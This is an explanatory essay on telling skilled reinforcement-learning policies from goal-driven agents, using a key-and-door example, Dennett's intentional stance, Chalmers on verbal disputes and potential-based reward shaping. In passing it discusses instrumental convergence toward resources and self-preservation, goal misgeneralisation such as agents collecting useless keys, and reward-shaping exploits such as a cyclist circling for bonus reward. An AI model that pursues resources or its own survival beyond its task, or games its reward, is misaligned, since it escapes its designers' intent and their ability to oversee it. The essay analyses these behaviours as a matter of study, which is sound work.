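# Skilled policies and goal-driven agents: when behaviour can tell them apart

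## Being good at getting resources and wanting them

Reinforcement learning trains computer programs by trial and error. The program acts, a scoring rule gives the result a numerical score, and a learning algorithm adjusts the program so that it scores higher in future. In many tasks, a high score requires resources such as money, fuel, tools or computing time, so programs that do well in this training tend to be good at gathering them.

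People describe a program that gathers resources in two ways, often together. In the skill description, the program gets resources because it is good at tasks where they help, while in the goal description it gets them because having them is one of its goals. The difference matters for predicting what the program will do in situations unlike its training. A program with resources as a goal should keep collecting them after they stop being useful, but one that is only skilled at its training tasks has no reason to. However, some pairs of descriptions predict exactly the same behaviour in every situation anyone could build, and a disagreement over such a pair is only about wording.

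### Policies, rewards and goals

Sutton and Barto (2018), in the field's standard textbook, *Reinforcement Learning*, split every task into an agent, which makes the choices, and an environment, which is everything the agent cannot change at will. Even a robot's own motors and sensors usually count as environment, and so does whatever computes the reward, which is a single number. The chapter *Finite Markov Decision Processes* describes how the two interact. At each step, the agent receives some representation of the environment's state and picks an action, and one step later it gets a reward and finds itself in a new state.

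A policy is the rule that maps an agent's observations to its actions. Formally, it gives the probability π(a|s) of choosing each action a in each state s. The definition doesn't restrict how the rule works inside, so a lookup table and a neural network that plans twenty moves ahead are both policies.

Later rewards usually count for less than earlier ones. The quantity to maximise is the return, G = R₁ + γR₂ + γ²R₃ + …, where the discount rate γ lies between 0 and 1. If γ = 0.9, a reward of 1 is worth 1 at the first step, 0.9 at the second and 0.81 at the third. A policy is optimal if no other policy has a higher expected return.

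The term "reward function" can mislead because it has two meanings. It can mean the training signal, a formula that programmers write and the learning algorithm uses to adjust the policy. It can also mean a representation of a goal, which an observer infers by asking which scoring of states would make a finished policy's behaviour optimal. Sutton and Barto use the training signal both to adjust the policy and to represent its goal. Their "reward hypothesis", in *Finite Markov Decision Processes*, is that "all of what we mean by goals and purposes" amounts to maximising the expected sum of such a signal. Even if this is right, the scoring that best fits a finished policy may not be the one the programmers used to train it.

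*Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) gives the usual definitions of two kinds of goal. An instrumental goal is valued for what it helps achieve, while a terminal (or final) goal is an end in itself. Money is an instrumental goal for someone saving for a house and a terminal goal for a miser, but their bank statements may look the same for years.

Skilled policies and goal-driven agents are hardest to tell apart when they acquire resources, because resources help with nearly everything. The philosopher Nick Bostrom's instrumental convergence thesis holds that a few intermediate aims, including acquiring resources and staying in existence, would help an agent towards almost any final goal, so agents with very different final goals will probably share them. In the passage that *The Veto Variable* (2026) quotes, Bostrom says that an agent may care about its survival "instrumentally" without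 caring about it "intrinsically".

Programmers can blur the line between being good at getting resources and wanting them by training a program to treat a means as an end. *Finite Markov Decision Processes* warns that a chess program should be rewarded only for winning, because one that is also rewarded for capturing pieces might find ways to capture them even if it loses the game. The harder case is a program that is rewarded only for winning.

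### A room with a key

Suppose a room has a key and a door, with a goal behind the door. Reaching the goal gives a reward of 1 and ends the run. Everything else, including picking up the key, gives a reward of 0. Picking up the key takes one step, and so does going through the door to the goal.

In the locked room, the door opens only for an agent that holds the key. The quickest way to the goal is to take the key and then go through the door, which takes two steps. In the unlocked room, the key is in the same place but the door is open, so the goal is one step away. Fetching the key first adds a step without any benefit, and with γ = 0.9 it lowers the return from 1 to 0.9.

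Suppose a policy is trained only in locked rooms, thousands of them, and finishes with top marks. It takes the key every time, because there is no other way to get the reward of 1. Training leaves open what the policy will do in its first unlocked room, because no behaviour there was ever scored. It might walk straight to the goal. It might fetch the key first because it has come to value keys for themselves. Or it might pick up any key in view by something like reflex, without having anything that deserves to be called a goal. All of these policies have identical records in the locked rooms. The situation is easy enough to build with real systems. In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) put a language model into grids very like these two rooms, and it sometimes picked up the useless key.

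### An inference in three steps

A common worry about trained systems runs like this:

1. The policy gathers resources in every training task.
2. So it wants resources.
3. So it will gather resources where they do not serve the task.

Few people state the argument this baldly, but it is easy to hear in casual talk about "power-hungry" AI, and each step sounds plausible when read quickly. The problem is that no single meaning of "wants" supports both step 2 and step 3. If wanting the key means seeking it as a means to something else, step 2 is a reasonable conclusion from the locked rooms, but step 3 does not follow, because the key is not a means to anything in the unlocked room. If wanting the key means seeking it for its own sake, step 3 does follow, at least where the key is valued enough to justify the extra step. However, the locked rooms then give no support for step 2, since a policy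 that cares only about the goal would behave the same way in all of them.

*The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (Ngo, Chan and Mindermann, 2022) suggests that since many real-world tasks require resources, training could consistently reinforce a goal of acquiring them. This rests on the rule of thumb that, other things equal, a policy is more likely to learn a goal the more consistently that goal is correlated with reward. The paper's analogy is human evolution, which left people with goals such as social approval that were correlated with reproductive success among our ancestors. In the locked rooms, holding the key comes before every reward, so the correlation is about as strong as it can be.

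That is a hypothesis about how learning generalises, and it may well be true of some systems. Ngo and colleagues describe an experiment in which an agent learned to open boxes with keys while keys were scarce, then kept collecting keys in a test where most of them had no box left to open. So something like step 3 does happen, but step 1 does not establish that training tends to produce it. Whether it happens also depends on the training mix. Ngo and colleagues expect a wider range of tasks to remove many of these accidental correlations, though perhaps not all. In the room example, if training included some unlocked rooms, getting the key would lower return in some runs.

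Even when step 3 comes true, it is poor evidence for step 2, for two further reasons. First, a reflex would also produce the detour. Second, behaviour that doesn't serve the assigned task may still serve another goal. A system with a final goal its makers never intended might accumulate money that its task has no use for, purely as a means to that goal. Bostrom's thesis is mostly about this case, which the room excludes because it contains nothing else to pursue.

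Some writers use "wants" in another sense. In Nate Soares's 2023 essay *Ability to solve long-horizon tasks correlates with wanting things*, a system wants an outcome "in the behaviorist sense" if it brings the outcome about from many starting points and despite many obstacles. Nobody would say that an ordinary blender wants to blend apples, but people might start to if it spat out oranges, crawled to the pantry and loaded itself with apples. Soares makes no claim about what goes on inside the system. If a policy gets the key whenever the door is locked, wherever the key is and whatever furniture is in the way, it wants the key in this sense while the door is locked. That doesn't settle whether it would still go for the key once the door is open, so wanting in Soares's sense doesn't justify the inference from step 2 to step 3 either.

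### Taking the word away

Because "want" has so many meanings, two people can easily disagree over whether a policy wants keys while agreeing on everything else about it. David Chalmers's *Verbal Disputes* (2011) gives a way to tell whether such a dispute is verbal, meaning that it arises wholly because the parties disagree about what some term means. The standard example comes from William James. A man walks round a tree while a squirrel on the trunk keeps the tree between them, and bystanders argue over whether he goes round the squirrel. He does in the sense of passing to its north, east, south and west, but not in the sense of getting behind it. Once the bystanders separate these two meanings, they have nothing left to argue about.

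Separating meanings is hard when a word has no clean definition, so Chalmers proposes the method of elimination. The parties stop using the disputed word and look for a sentence in the remaining vocabulary that they still really disagree about, where that disagreement is part of the original one. If they find one, the dispute was at least partly about the world. Otherwise, it was probably about the word.

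Two people who have watched a policy take the key in a thousand locked rooms may disagree about whether it wants keys or is just good at getting through doors. One way to test whether they disagree about more than words is to ban "wants" and close relatives such as "desires" and "is after", then ask both what the policy will do when the door is already open. If one predicts a detour to the key and the other predicts a straight walk to the goal, their disagreement is substantive, and running the policy in an unlocked room would provide evidence about who is right. If both predict the straight walk, and also agree about every other room and about the policy's workings, their dispute is only verbal. As Chalmers points out, whether a dispute over a sentence like "the policy wants keys" is verbal or substantive depends on who is arguing and what they already agree about.

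For this kind of case, Chalmers also suggests putting subscripts on the banned word. Wants₁ can mean "seeks as a means" and wants₂ can mean "seeks for its own sake". Both observers can accept that the policy wants₁ keys when doors are locked, which leaves only wants₂ in dispute. "For its own sake" is close in meaning to "wants", so it is worth banning too. The remaining question is roughly whether the policy would give something up to get a key in a place where having the key leads to nothing else.

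One run may not settle the dispute. If the policy makes the detour, the sceptic can still attribute it to reflex. The two sides then have to find another sentence they disagree about, perhaps one about what the policy does when something blocks its usual path to the key. On Chalmers's working criterion, that disagreement counts as part of the original dispute if agreeing on the sentence, in either direction, would lead reasonable parties to agree on the original as well.

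Chalmers allows one exception, for a language with only one moral word, because banning that word would leave speakers unable to state a moral disagreement that may be real. Someone who uses "wanting" to mean a felt craving could try to claim the same exception. But that dispute would be about experience, and we can make predictions about keys and doors without the word.

Calling a dispute verbal is also a strong accusation, and *(Mere) Verbalness and Substantivity Revisited* attaches a heavy burden of proof to it in philosophy, where people usually choose their words with care. For a dispute about a trained policy to be verbal, the two descriptions have to agree about every room that anyone could build, not just the locked ones.

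### Where a difference could show up

Amin and Singh (2016), in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, make that requirement exact. Inverse reinforcement learning works backwards from behaviour to a reward function that would explain it, and usually many reward functions fit. In their example, an agent in a maze takes a shortest path to a square x from any starting square. Perhaps only x carries reward, or perhaps another square, y, carries a smaller reward and the agent passes through y whenever a shortest path to x allows it. The agent's behaviour in that maze fits both explanations. When the walls are moved so that x is at least eleven steps away and y at most four, the agent goes to y instead, which shows that y also carries reward.

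They call this sort of ambiguity experimental, since another experiment can remove it. They call the other sort representational, and no experiment can remove it, because doubling every reward or adding the same constant to every state's reward doesn't change the optimal policy in any environment. They define two reward functions as behaviourally equivalent if both have the same optimal policies in every environment that could be built on the same set of states.

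For a trained policy, it helps to divide the differences that behaviour can reveal into three cases, according to whether they already appear in training.

Some differences show up in training. A policy for which each step spent holding a key counts for more than reaching the goal would pick up the key in the locked room and then stay where it was, because reaching the goal ends the run. It would never collect the reward of 1, so training would weed it out. High scores rule out goals like that, but not much else. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025) argue in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models* that task performance is better evidence of what a system can do than of how fully it uses its abilities to pursue a given goal.

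Other differences show only in environments outside the training set. A policy that places a modest value on keys for their own sake and a policy that places none on them behave the same in locked rooms, but may behave differently in the first unlocked one. The three-step inference goes wrong here because it assumes that behaviour in locked rooms settles how a policy will behave in an unlocked one. Two descriptions of a policy differ in behavioural content if they predict different behaviour in some possible environment, even one that nobody has built yet.

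An agent that values the goal at 1 and the key at 0 will behave the same, however the doors are arranged, as one that values the goal at 100 and the key at 0. We can call this difference verbal, meaning that the two descriptions predict the same behaviour in every possible environment. Chalmers's test is a little stricter about what counts as verbal. Two people who agree about all behaviour might still disagree about what happens inside the network, and under his test that disagreement is real. How much that disagreement matters for the word "wants" depends partly on one's view of goals. It matters much less to the philosopher Daniel Dennett, who ties having a goal closely to being predictable as a rational agent with that goal, than to someone who thinks a goal has to be represented somewhere inside the agent.

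## What the intentional stance can and cannot settle

The intentional stance is Dennett's term for predicting a system's behaviour by treating it as a rational agent with beliefs and desires. In his view, whether a policy wants keys depends on how well we can predict its behaviour this way. The approach works better for deciding whether a system has goals than for deciding which goals it has.

### Three ways to predict a system

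Dennett's *True Believers* (1981) describes three strategies for predicting what a system will do. The physical stance works from the system's physical make-up and the laws of physics. A chemist uses it on an unfamiliar material, and a cook uses it to predict what will happen to a pot left too long on the burner. In principle it works on everything, but in practice nobody could use it to predict a computer's next chess move.

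The design stance ignores the physics and assumes that the system will work as designed. Almost anyone can tell when an alarm clock will ring by looking at it, without knowing whether it runs on a spring or a battery. If the clock is broken or, in Dennett's example, full of liquid helium, the prediction fails and the observer has to go back to physics.

The intentional stance ignores the design as well. The observer decides to treat the system as a rational agent, then works out what it ought to believe given its situation and what it ought to want given its purpose. The observer predicts that the system will do whatever best serves those desires, given those beliefs. Someone who has never seen a chess computer's code can predict that it won't take a knight if doing so means losing a rook a few moves later. The observer often can't predict the exact move, but can narrow the many legal moves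 down to perhaps half a dozen.

Dennett also gives rules for choosing which desires to attribute. The basic rule is to attribute the desires the system ought to have, which for people include survival, food and comfort. A further rule is to attribute a desire for whatever the system believes is the best means to something else it desires. Attributing bizarre or harmful desires requires a special explanation of how the system came to have them.

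The intentional stance isn't always worth taking. *Agents and Devices* (Orseau, McGill and Legg, 2018) illustrates this with a stone, a thermostat and a game-playing computer, all borrowed from Dennett's later essay *Intentional Systems Theory* (2007). Newtonian physics directly gives the parabola that a falling stone follows, whereas saying that the stone wants to reach the ground doesn't explain why it takes that curve and not another. The thermostat is a borderline case, because the rule "if the room is too cold, start heating" and the goal "keep the room close to the set temperature" are about equally simple.

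### Why Dennett thinks prediction is enough

In *True Believers*, Dennett argues that "all there is to being a true believer" is being reliably predictable from the intentional stance. By this account, a system has whatever beliefs and desires the most predictive interpretation of it includes. Dennett therefore rejects the common view that the chess computer only behaves as if it wanted to win.

An obvious objection to the intentional stance is that it makes everything a believer. Dennett's own example is a lectern in a lecture hall that supposedly believes it stands at the centre of the civilised world and wants above all to stay there. A rational agent with that belief and desire would stay put, as the lectern does. Dennett replies that the stance gives no predictive power here, since we already knew the lectern would do nothing and chose its beliefs and desires to fit. In *Get Real*, Dennett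 (1994) adds that a single successful prediction counts for little. With people and chess computers, an observer can make any number of new predictions, and the vast majority do far better than chance.

A second objection is that predictive power depends on who is predicting. Dennett considers Martians who can calculate the movement of every particle on Earth and so don't need the intentional stance. They could predict the exact finger movements a stockbroker makes to order 500 shares of General Motors. But they would miss a real pattern unless they also saw that countless other movements, by many other people, would have had the same effect on the market. So although observers are free to choose whether to take the stance, its success is an objective matter.

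In *Real Patterns*, Dennett (1991) argues that a pattern is real if some description of the data is shorter than a list of every item. A picture of 900 black and white dots takes 900 bits to send dot by dot, but far fewer if it consists of black bars with a few stray dots. Dennett applies the test to the Game of Life, a grid whose cells switch on or off according to how many of their neighbours are on. In principle, someone could build an arrangement of cells that plays chess against itself. An observer who recognised the chess game could predict the arrangement's future by working out White's best move, instead of tracking a few trillion cells through a few hundred thousand steps.

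Realists about desire require more than a pattern in behaviour. The best known, the philosopher Jerry Fodor, held that beliefs and desires are real only if they correspond to structures in the brain. Stich, in *Connectionism, Realism, and realism*, describes this as the view that the internal states causing behaviour divide up roughly as talk of beliefs and desires does. On this view, a network that behaves as if it wanted keys does not want them unless some internal state plays the role of that desire. Ned Block's imagined machine, which converses by looking up every reply in a giant table, is meant to show that behaviour alone can mislead.

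Dennett answers that the same pattern can have very different causes. In *Real Patterns*, he produces pictures of black bars in two ways. One process prints clean bars and then adds noise, while the other starts with blurry clusters of dots and sharpens their edges. For many purposes, we can sensibly call both results bars and ignore the difference. Dennett thinks some version of Fodor's hypothesis may well be true of people, but that this would be a separate discovery about brains, not part of what "believes" and "wants" mean.

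This reply is convincing about prediction, but it leaves the realist's question open. Two networks could behave identically in every room while only one of them contains anything that stands for a key. Dennett and the realist could agree on all of that and still disagree about whether both networks want keys, but by Chalmers's test they would then be arguing about the word "want".

### Two interpretations of the key policy

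Two observers can take the intentional stance towards the policy trained in locked rooms. The first says the policy wants the goal and knows that keys open doors, so by Dennett's rule about means it wants the key as an instrumental goal. The second says the policy also wants keys for their own sake. Both observers predict the same behaviour in the locked rooms.

Dennett accepts that rival interpretations can be equally good. In *Real Patterns*, Brown and Jones have different accounts of what Ella believes and wants. They usually make the same predictions, but sometimes they disagree about something as serious as whether she will kill herself. Each is right on some of these occasions, and neither can find a pattern in the mistakes that would improve their account. Dennett concludes that there may be no deeper fact about which of them has described Ella's real beliefs.

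The tie between the two observers of the key policy is different, because it comes from a lack of evidence. Brown and Jones have compared their accounts in cases where the predictions differ, but the two observers have only seen the policy in locked rooms. If the policy fetched the useless key in a hundred unlocked rooms, the first observer would lose a hundred bets in a row, unless they changed their account of what the policy believes. The second observer would then have the better interpretation by Dennett's criterion. Dennett's view gives no reason to think the tie in the locked rooms is permanent.

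### Weighing agents against devices

Orseau and colleagues offer a way to measure whether a goal predicts a system's behaviour better than a mechanical rule does, which Dennett does not provide. They leave out the design stance and compare two kinds of description. A device description is an input-output rule that gives the probability of each next output directly from what has happened so far. An agent description gives a reward function, here representing a goal, and predicts that the system will usually do what best serves that goal.

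Bayes' rule then says how far the observed behaviour supports each kind. If the observer starts out thinking that agent and device are equally likely, the formula is:

P(agent | behaviour) = M_g / (M_g + M_d)

M_g is the weighted average of the probabilities that the agent descriptions assign to the system's outputs given its inputs. M_d is the same average for the device descriptions. To allow for imperfect agents, the calculation assumes that each takes a best action with probability 1 − ε and some other action with probability ε, and it averages over possible values of ε.

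Orseau and colleagues tried this on a triangle that moves up, down, left or right in a small grid with walls and four coloured balloons. The device descriptions can use only the triangle's last move and the kind of cell in front of it. Six kinds of cell and four moves give 24 situations and about 10¹⁴ possible rule tables. The agent descriptions can use the whole map and have four possible goals, one for each balloon. The experimenters chose the triangle's moves themselves, so they were testing the method, not a trained policy.

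For each path, the table shows the negative natural logarithm of its probability under each kind of description. Lower values are better, and a difference of 1 multiplies the odds in favour of the description with the lower value by about 2.7.

| Path of the triangle | Device cost | Agent cost |
|---|---|---|
| Running in circles for 25 steps | 18.0 | 37.5 |
| Turning whenever it meets a wall | 20.1 | 45.6 |
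| Straight to the magenta balloon | 18.2 | 11.3 |
| To the blue balloon in 66 steps, where 36 would do | 83.5 | 72.0 |
| 100 random moves | 141.6 | 144.1 |
| Towards one balloon, then to another | 64.5 | 30.3 if goals can change, 92.1 if not |

Most of these results match common sense. Going straight to the magenta balloon makes an agent about 940 times as likely as a device, while running in circles favours a device by hundreds of millions to one. Random moves fit both descriptions badly. A clumsy route to a distant balloon still favours an agent, because the simple device rules can hardly produce it.

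The path in the last row looks like an agent's only if the observer allows agents to change their goals midway. Otherwise it looks like a device's. The wall-following result has a similar weakness, because the agent descriptions could use only four goals. Orseau and colleagues note that one might be tempted to say that the triangle wants to avoid walls, but this goal was not among the four, so it was never compared with the device rule.

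The same formulas apply to the locked room. Suppose there are two possible actions at each step and the policy chooses correctly at both steps in each of 1,000 rooms. The device model treats the policy's behaviour before and after it has the key as two separate unknowns, and it gives the whole record a probability of 1/1001². The agent model already specifies which action serves the goal, so its only unknown is how reliable the policy is, and it gives the record a probability of 1/2001. The odds are about 500 to 1 in favour of an agent.

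But suppose that the agent model contains two reward functions. One gives 1 for reaching the goal and nothing for the key, and the other also gives 0.2 for picking up the key. In the locked rooms, the same actions are best under both, so the record has a probability of 1/2001 under either. If the two started at even odds, they are still at even odds after 1,000 rooms. In the unlocked room, the best action depends on the reward function. Walking straight to the goal is worth 1 under both, while fetching the key first is worth 0.9 under the first and 1.1 under the second.

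The 500 to 1 result is also fragile, because it depends on the device model learning a separate error rate for each situation while the agent model has only one. If the device model instead consists of the four possible rule tables, equally weighted and each with a single error rate, the odds in favour of an agent fall to about 2 to 1 and stay there however many rooms the policy completes.

### Why simplicity does not settle it

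Orseau and colleagues discuss a more principled way to choose the device descriptions, in which every possible computer program is allowed and shorter ones get more weight. But some of those programs contain a general-purpose planner. An observer can turn any agent description into a device description by adding the planner, which lengthens it by a fixed amount. The odds in favour of an agent therefore can't exceed a fixed limit, however much behaviour the observer sees.

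Penalising programs for computing time weakens this effect, but it can cause the opposite problem. The agent descriptions aren't penalised for the time their planning takes, so everything may start to look like an agent. Orseau and colleagues suggest compensating by doubling the penalty on the length of an agent's goal. This is reasonable, but the observer has to choose it, and that choice can change whether a system looks like an agent.

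Even when a system's behaviour clearly favours describing it as an agent, we learn little about what happens inside it. AlphaGo, DeepMind's program for the board game go, included a policy network that chose moves from the current position. Orseau and colleagues point out that this network plays at a high level even without the full program's search through future moves. The network is purely reactive, yet a mechanical description of it is a huge list of apparently arbitrary numbers, while "it wants to win at the game of go" is very short.

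To predict a move from that short description, an observer has to know which moves are good, and in go that takes a strong player. Someone who can't play go can know the network's goal and still be unable to predict its next move. Whether the goal description is simpler therefore depends on whether the observer counts the work of using it.

### A goal for every system

The lectern example suggests that an observer can always invent beliefs and desires that fit. McGregor, timorl and Virgo (2025) prove a version of this in *Formalising the intentional stance 1*. They assume that the observer knows the system's entire policy, including how it would respond to any series of inputs, and ask whether that policy is optimal for some goal in some environment. The environment represents the system's beliefs as the observer interprets them, so it need not match the real one, and it comes with a signal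 that marks success. A policy is optimal if no other policy has a higher probability of succeeding at least once.

They find that every system has at least one interpretation of this kind, though it may be trivial. If success is certain whatever the system does, every policy is optimal, so even a stone can be interpreted as following an optimal policy.

One way to exclude such cases is to require that the system's policy be the only optimal one. McGregor and colleagues show that a system can be interpreted in this stricter way exactly when it is deterministic, meaning that it always does the same thing after the same history. Random systems fail because if a policy chooses randomly between two actions and is still optimal, both actions must be equally good, so a policy that always took the first would be optimal too. Deterministic systems can always meet this requirement because the observer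 can invent an environment in which success depends on doing exactly what the system does. The result assumes that the system has unlimited memory, since with limited memory the only optimal policy is sometimes a random one.

A goal and a set of beliefs can determine a single policy, but many combinations of goals and beliefs usually fit the same policy, even if an observer knows everything about the system's behaviour. McGregor and colleagues regard this as a strength of their approach because it captures the idea that an observer can choose how to apply the intentional stance.

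The framework also treats beliefs and goals together. If an interpretation fits at one moment, an updated version will fit at the next, provided the observer updates the system's supposed beliefs on what it has sensed and done, and on the assumption that it hasn't succeeded yet. The observer adds this assumption, even though the system may have no way of knowing whether it has succeeded, because only one success is needed. Further actions therefore matter only if success hasn't already happened.

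This gives the first observer of the key policy another way to explain why it fetches the key in an unlocked room. The policy may want keys, or it may want only the goal and believe that the door is locked. Dennett's rules limit this second explanation somewhat, because under them the observer must attribute mostly true beliefs and explain any false ones. But this false belief is easy to explain, since every door in the policy's training was locked. A detour in one unlocked room is therefore weaker evidence of wanting keys than it first appears, unless the observer has reason to think that the policy distinguishes unlocked doors from locked ones.

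### Agency relative to a frame

In *Agency Is Frame-Dependent*, Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025) argue that an observer has to make several choices before asking whether something is an agent. They start from a common definition, in which an agent has a boundary separating it from its surroundings, is the source of its own actions, has a goal, and adapts what it does to pursue that goal. They claim that each condition depends on a reference frame, a set of prior commitments about what counts as meeting it.

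The boundary between agent and environment is the easiest case. In a program that uses a neural network, the agent could be the whole network or just its last few layers, with the earlier layers counted as part of the environment. Whether a system is the source of its actions depends on which variables the observer includes in a causal model. Whether it adapts depends on what counts as a change. A policy that takes the key when the door is locked and ignores it when the door is open seems adaptive, but it also follows a fixed rule from inputs to actions.

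The goal condition raises the same problem as the lectern. Abel and colleagues observe that a broken thermostat, whose output is always 20°, can look like a device with the goal of setting the temperature to 20°, and that a rock could have the goal of convincing observers that it is a rock. To exclude such goals, an observer needs a further criterion, such as how useful the goal is for explaining the system.

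Depending on a frame of reference does not make agency a matter of taste. Speed also depends on one, and two people who choose the same frame will agree on how fast a train is going. But physics has exact rules for converting a speed from one frame to another, and Abel and colleagues have no such rules for agency. They say their argument is purely philosophical, and they leave a formal definition of frames for later work. They do establish that people who disagree about whether a policy is an agent should first check that they mean the same system and the same standard for having a goal.

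### How much predictive gain can do

Requiring goals to help with prediction is a good answer to the lectern and the rock. McGregor and colleagues prove that an interpretation always exists, but they don't prove that it is ever useful. An observer who invents a goal by copying out everything the system does learns nothing new and saves no space, so the goal fails Dennett's test for a real pattern. A later measure, maximum entropy goal-directedness, quantifies this kind of predictive gain.

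In *Comments on Dennett from a Cautious Ally*, the philosopher Jonathan Bennett argues that attributing a goal should do something more specific than shorten the description. It should group behaviours that no single mechanism explains. He considers an animal that seeks food in many different ways in response to many different sensations. Physiology is unlikely to reveal anything common and unique to these behaviours. But they all get the animal food, and an observer who sees this can make predictions that would otherwise be impossible. A simple thermostat does badly by this standard because a single mechanism explains everything it does.

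*Folk-Psychological Explanations* applies a related standard to a vending machine. Another writer had likened one of the machine's internal states to a desire for a nickel, but the comparison fails because the machine doesn't do whatever it "thinks" will bring it a nickel. The key policy might fail in the same way. Saying that the policy wants keys adds little to a description of its movements if it picks up the key only by one fixed series of them, but adds much more if it gets keys in many unrelated ways.

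None of this shows whether the system wants keys as a means or for their own sake when both explanations predict the same behaviour in every room so far. Simplicity seems to favour the first, since a reward function that values only the goal is shorter than one that also values keys. But this assumes that training favours simpler reward functions, which the locked rooms did not test. Ngo and colleagues' rule of thumb, that policies tend to learn goals closely correlated with reward, gives some reason to expect that the system wants keys for their own sake. If the system may be irrational, simplicity cannot identify what it prefers, as Stuart Armstrong and Sören Mindermann proved in 2018.

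Dennett's explanation of why the intentional stance works also gives a reason for caution. In *True Believers*, he says that it works on people because evolution designed them to believe and want what they ought to. A trained policy has to get that design from training, and training in locked rooms provides it only for locked doors. An observer who expects the policy to walk past the key when the door is open needs some other reason for that prediction.

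## Descriptions that no behaviour could tell apart

Two observers could watch a policy in every room anyone could build and still be unable to settle some disagreements about what it wants. A trivial example is whether reaching the goal scores 100 or 1, which only changes the units. Other disagreements look nothing like a change of units. An observer can say that the policy strongly desires keys, or even reverse its goals, and still predict exactly the same moves.

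### A bonus with a matching charge

The desire for keys comes from an engineering problem. Programmers often add extra training rewards to encourage progress, which is called reward shaping, but these can encourage badly wrong behaviour. In 1998 Jette Randløv and Preben Alstrøm rewarded a simulated cyclist for riding towards a goal but did not penalise it for riding away, and it rode in circles around the starting point. Klassen's lecture slides *Policy invariance under reward transformations* (2016) reduce the problem to a row of four positions with a goal at the end. Each step along the row gives a reward of −1, and the last step, into the goal, gives 100. If a programmer adds 3 for every forward step along the row, going forward gives 2 while going back still gives −1. A cyclist that keeps going forward and back gains 1 per round trip, so without discounting it earns the most by never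 reaching the goal.

The cure is to charge 3 for every backward step. Shuffling to and fro then costs 2, exactly as it did before anyone added a bonus. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, turned this cure into a general recipe. Give each state s a number Φ(s), its potential, and whenever the agent moves from s to s′, add this to its reward:

F(s, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

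The shaping term F gives the agent a bonus for entering a state with a high potential and a penalty for leaving it. Ng and colleagues proved that adding F to the reward never changes which policies are optimal.

The proof needs little more than addition. Suppose a run passes through the states s₀, s₁, s₂ and so on up to s_T. The extra reward on the first step is γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀). On the second step it is γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁), but rewards on that step count for γ times as much, so it contributes γ²Φ(s₂) − γΦ(s₁). The first step added γΦ(s₁) and the second takes it away again. The third step takes away γ²Φ(s₂) in the same way, and so on down the line. Only the two ends of the sum remain:

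total extra reward = γᵀΦ(s_T) − Φ(s₀)

If the run ends at s_T, the recipe requires the final state to have a potential of 0, so the first term vanishes. If the run never ends, the first term shrinks towards 0 along with γᵀ, as long as the potentials are bounded. That leaves −Φ(s₀), which depends only on where the run started. The agent can't change that, so every policy's return shifts by the same amount and their ranking stays the same. Klassen points out that this applies to mediocre policies as well as optimal ones.

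The argument does not depend on where the walls are or which doors are locked. Jenner, van Hoof and Gleave (2022), in *Calculus on MDPs*, compare the potential to potential energy in physics. The energy needed to carry a load up a hill against gravity depends on where the climb starts and ends, not on the path taken.

### A desire for keys that changes nothing

In the room with the key, γ is again 0.9. Holding the key has a potential of 0.5, and every other state has a potential of 0. Picking up the key now earns 0.9 × 0.5 − 0 = 0.45. Going through the door with it earns the usual 1 for the goal, minus 0.5. Standing still with the key in hand earns 0.9 × 0.5 − 0.5 = −0.05 per step.

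| What the policy does | Original rewards | Return | Rewards with the potential | Return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Locked room: key, then door | 0, 1 | 0.9 | 0.45, 0.5 | 0.9 |
| Locked room: takes the key and keeps it for ever | 0, 0, 0, … | 0 | 0.45, −0.05, −0.05, … | 0 |
| Unlocked room: straight to the goal | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Unlocked room: key, then door | 0, 1 | 0.9 | 0.45, 0.5 | 0.9 |

The hoarder's charges of 0.05 start on the second step. Since 0.9 + 0.81 + 0.729 + … adds up to 9, the charges total 0.45 and cancel the bonus.

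This agent does the same things as an agent that cares only about the goal, though an observer who saw only the rewards with the potential might say that it is pleased to get a key, slowly tires of holding it and hates to part with it. Making the desire stronger doesn't change the behaviour. With a potential of 500, the reward is 450 for picking up the key and −499 for going through the door, and the return in the locked room is still 450 − 0.9 × 499 = 0.9. With a negative potential, the agent would seem to dread keys and be relieved to get rid of them, but it would still behave the same way.

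This result depends entirely on the charge. The agent in the previous section that received 0.2 for picking up a key took the detour in the unlocked room because it kept the 0.2. Whether an agent is later charged for satisfying a desire therefore affects its behaviour more than the size of the desire does.

Under Ng and colleagues' recipe, single steps round a loop can earn extra reward, as Bahrpeyma (2026) explains in *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*, but looping never improves the total. If the policy could also drop the key, each pick-up would still earn 0.45. Dropping it one step later would subtract 0.5, which is worth 0.45 at the moment of pick-up, so the two cancel.

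The cancellation has two conditions that matter when deciding whether a desire is only verbal. One is that the agent gives back any remaining potential when the run ends. *Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) explains that each step takes back the potential added by the step before it, but no step follows the last one to take back what it added. Imagine a room where a clock stops the run after one step, too soon to reach the goal. If the agent could finish with the key in hand and keep its 0.45, it would grab the key, while an agent that cares only about the goal would have no reason to, so their behaviour would differ. *Potential-Based Reward Shaping For Intrinsic Motivation* (2024) avoids this by setting the potential to zero at the last step of every run. Its method turns curiosity bonuses into potentials, which kept agents from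 settling on a suboptimal policy in DoorKey, a small grid task with a key and a locked door.

The other condition is that the discount rate in F matches the agent's own. If the potential is 5 and the bonuses and charges are calculated for γ = 0.9, but the agent is more impatient, with γ = 0.5, then keeping the key for ever is worth 4 to it and using the key on the door only 2.5, so it keeps the key. Without the potential, it would have gone through the door. People may not discount at a constant rate. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting*, cite extensive evidence that hyperbolic discounting, in which the rate falls with delay, describes people better. They show that behaviour then generally reveals too little about the reward function even to identify the right optimal policy.

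### How far the ambiguity goes

Ng and colleagues also proved a converse. Apart from rescaling, any change to the rewards that lacks this form can make a different policy optimal, unless we know more about the environment. Their proof allows for every conceivable environment, including ones where an agent can jump from any state to any other. Jenner and colleagues show that the converse still holds when some moves are ruled out, provided that wherever two next states are possible, some layout would let the agent choose between them. So even if we know the agent is in a grid and can't teleport, potentials are still the only additions that are safe for every task and every remaining layout.

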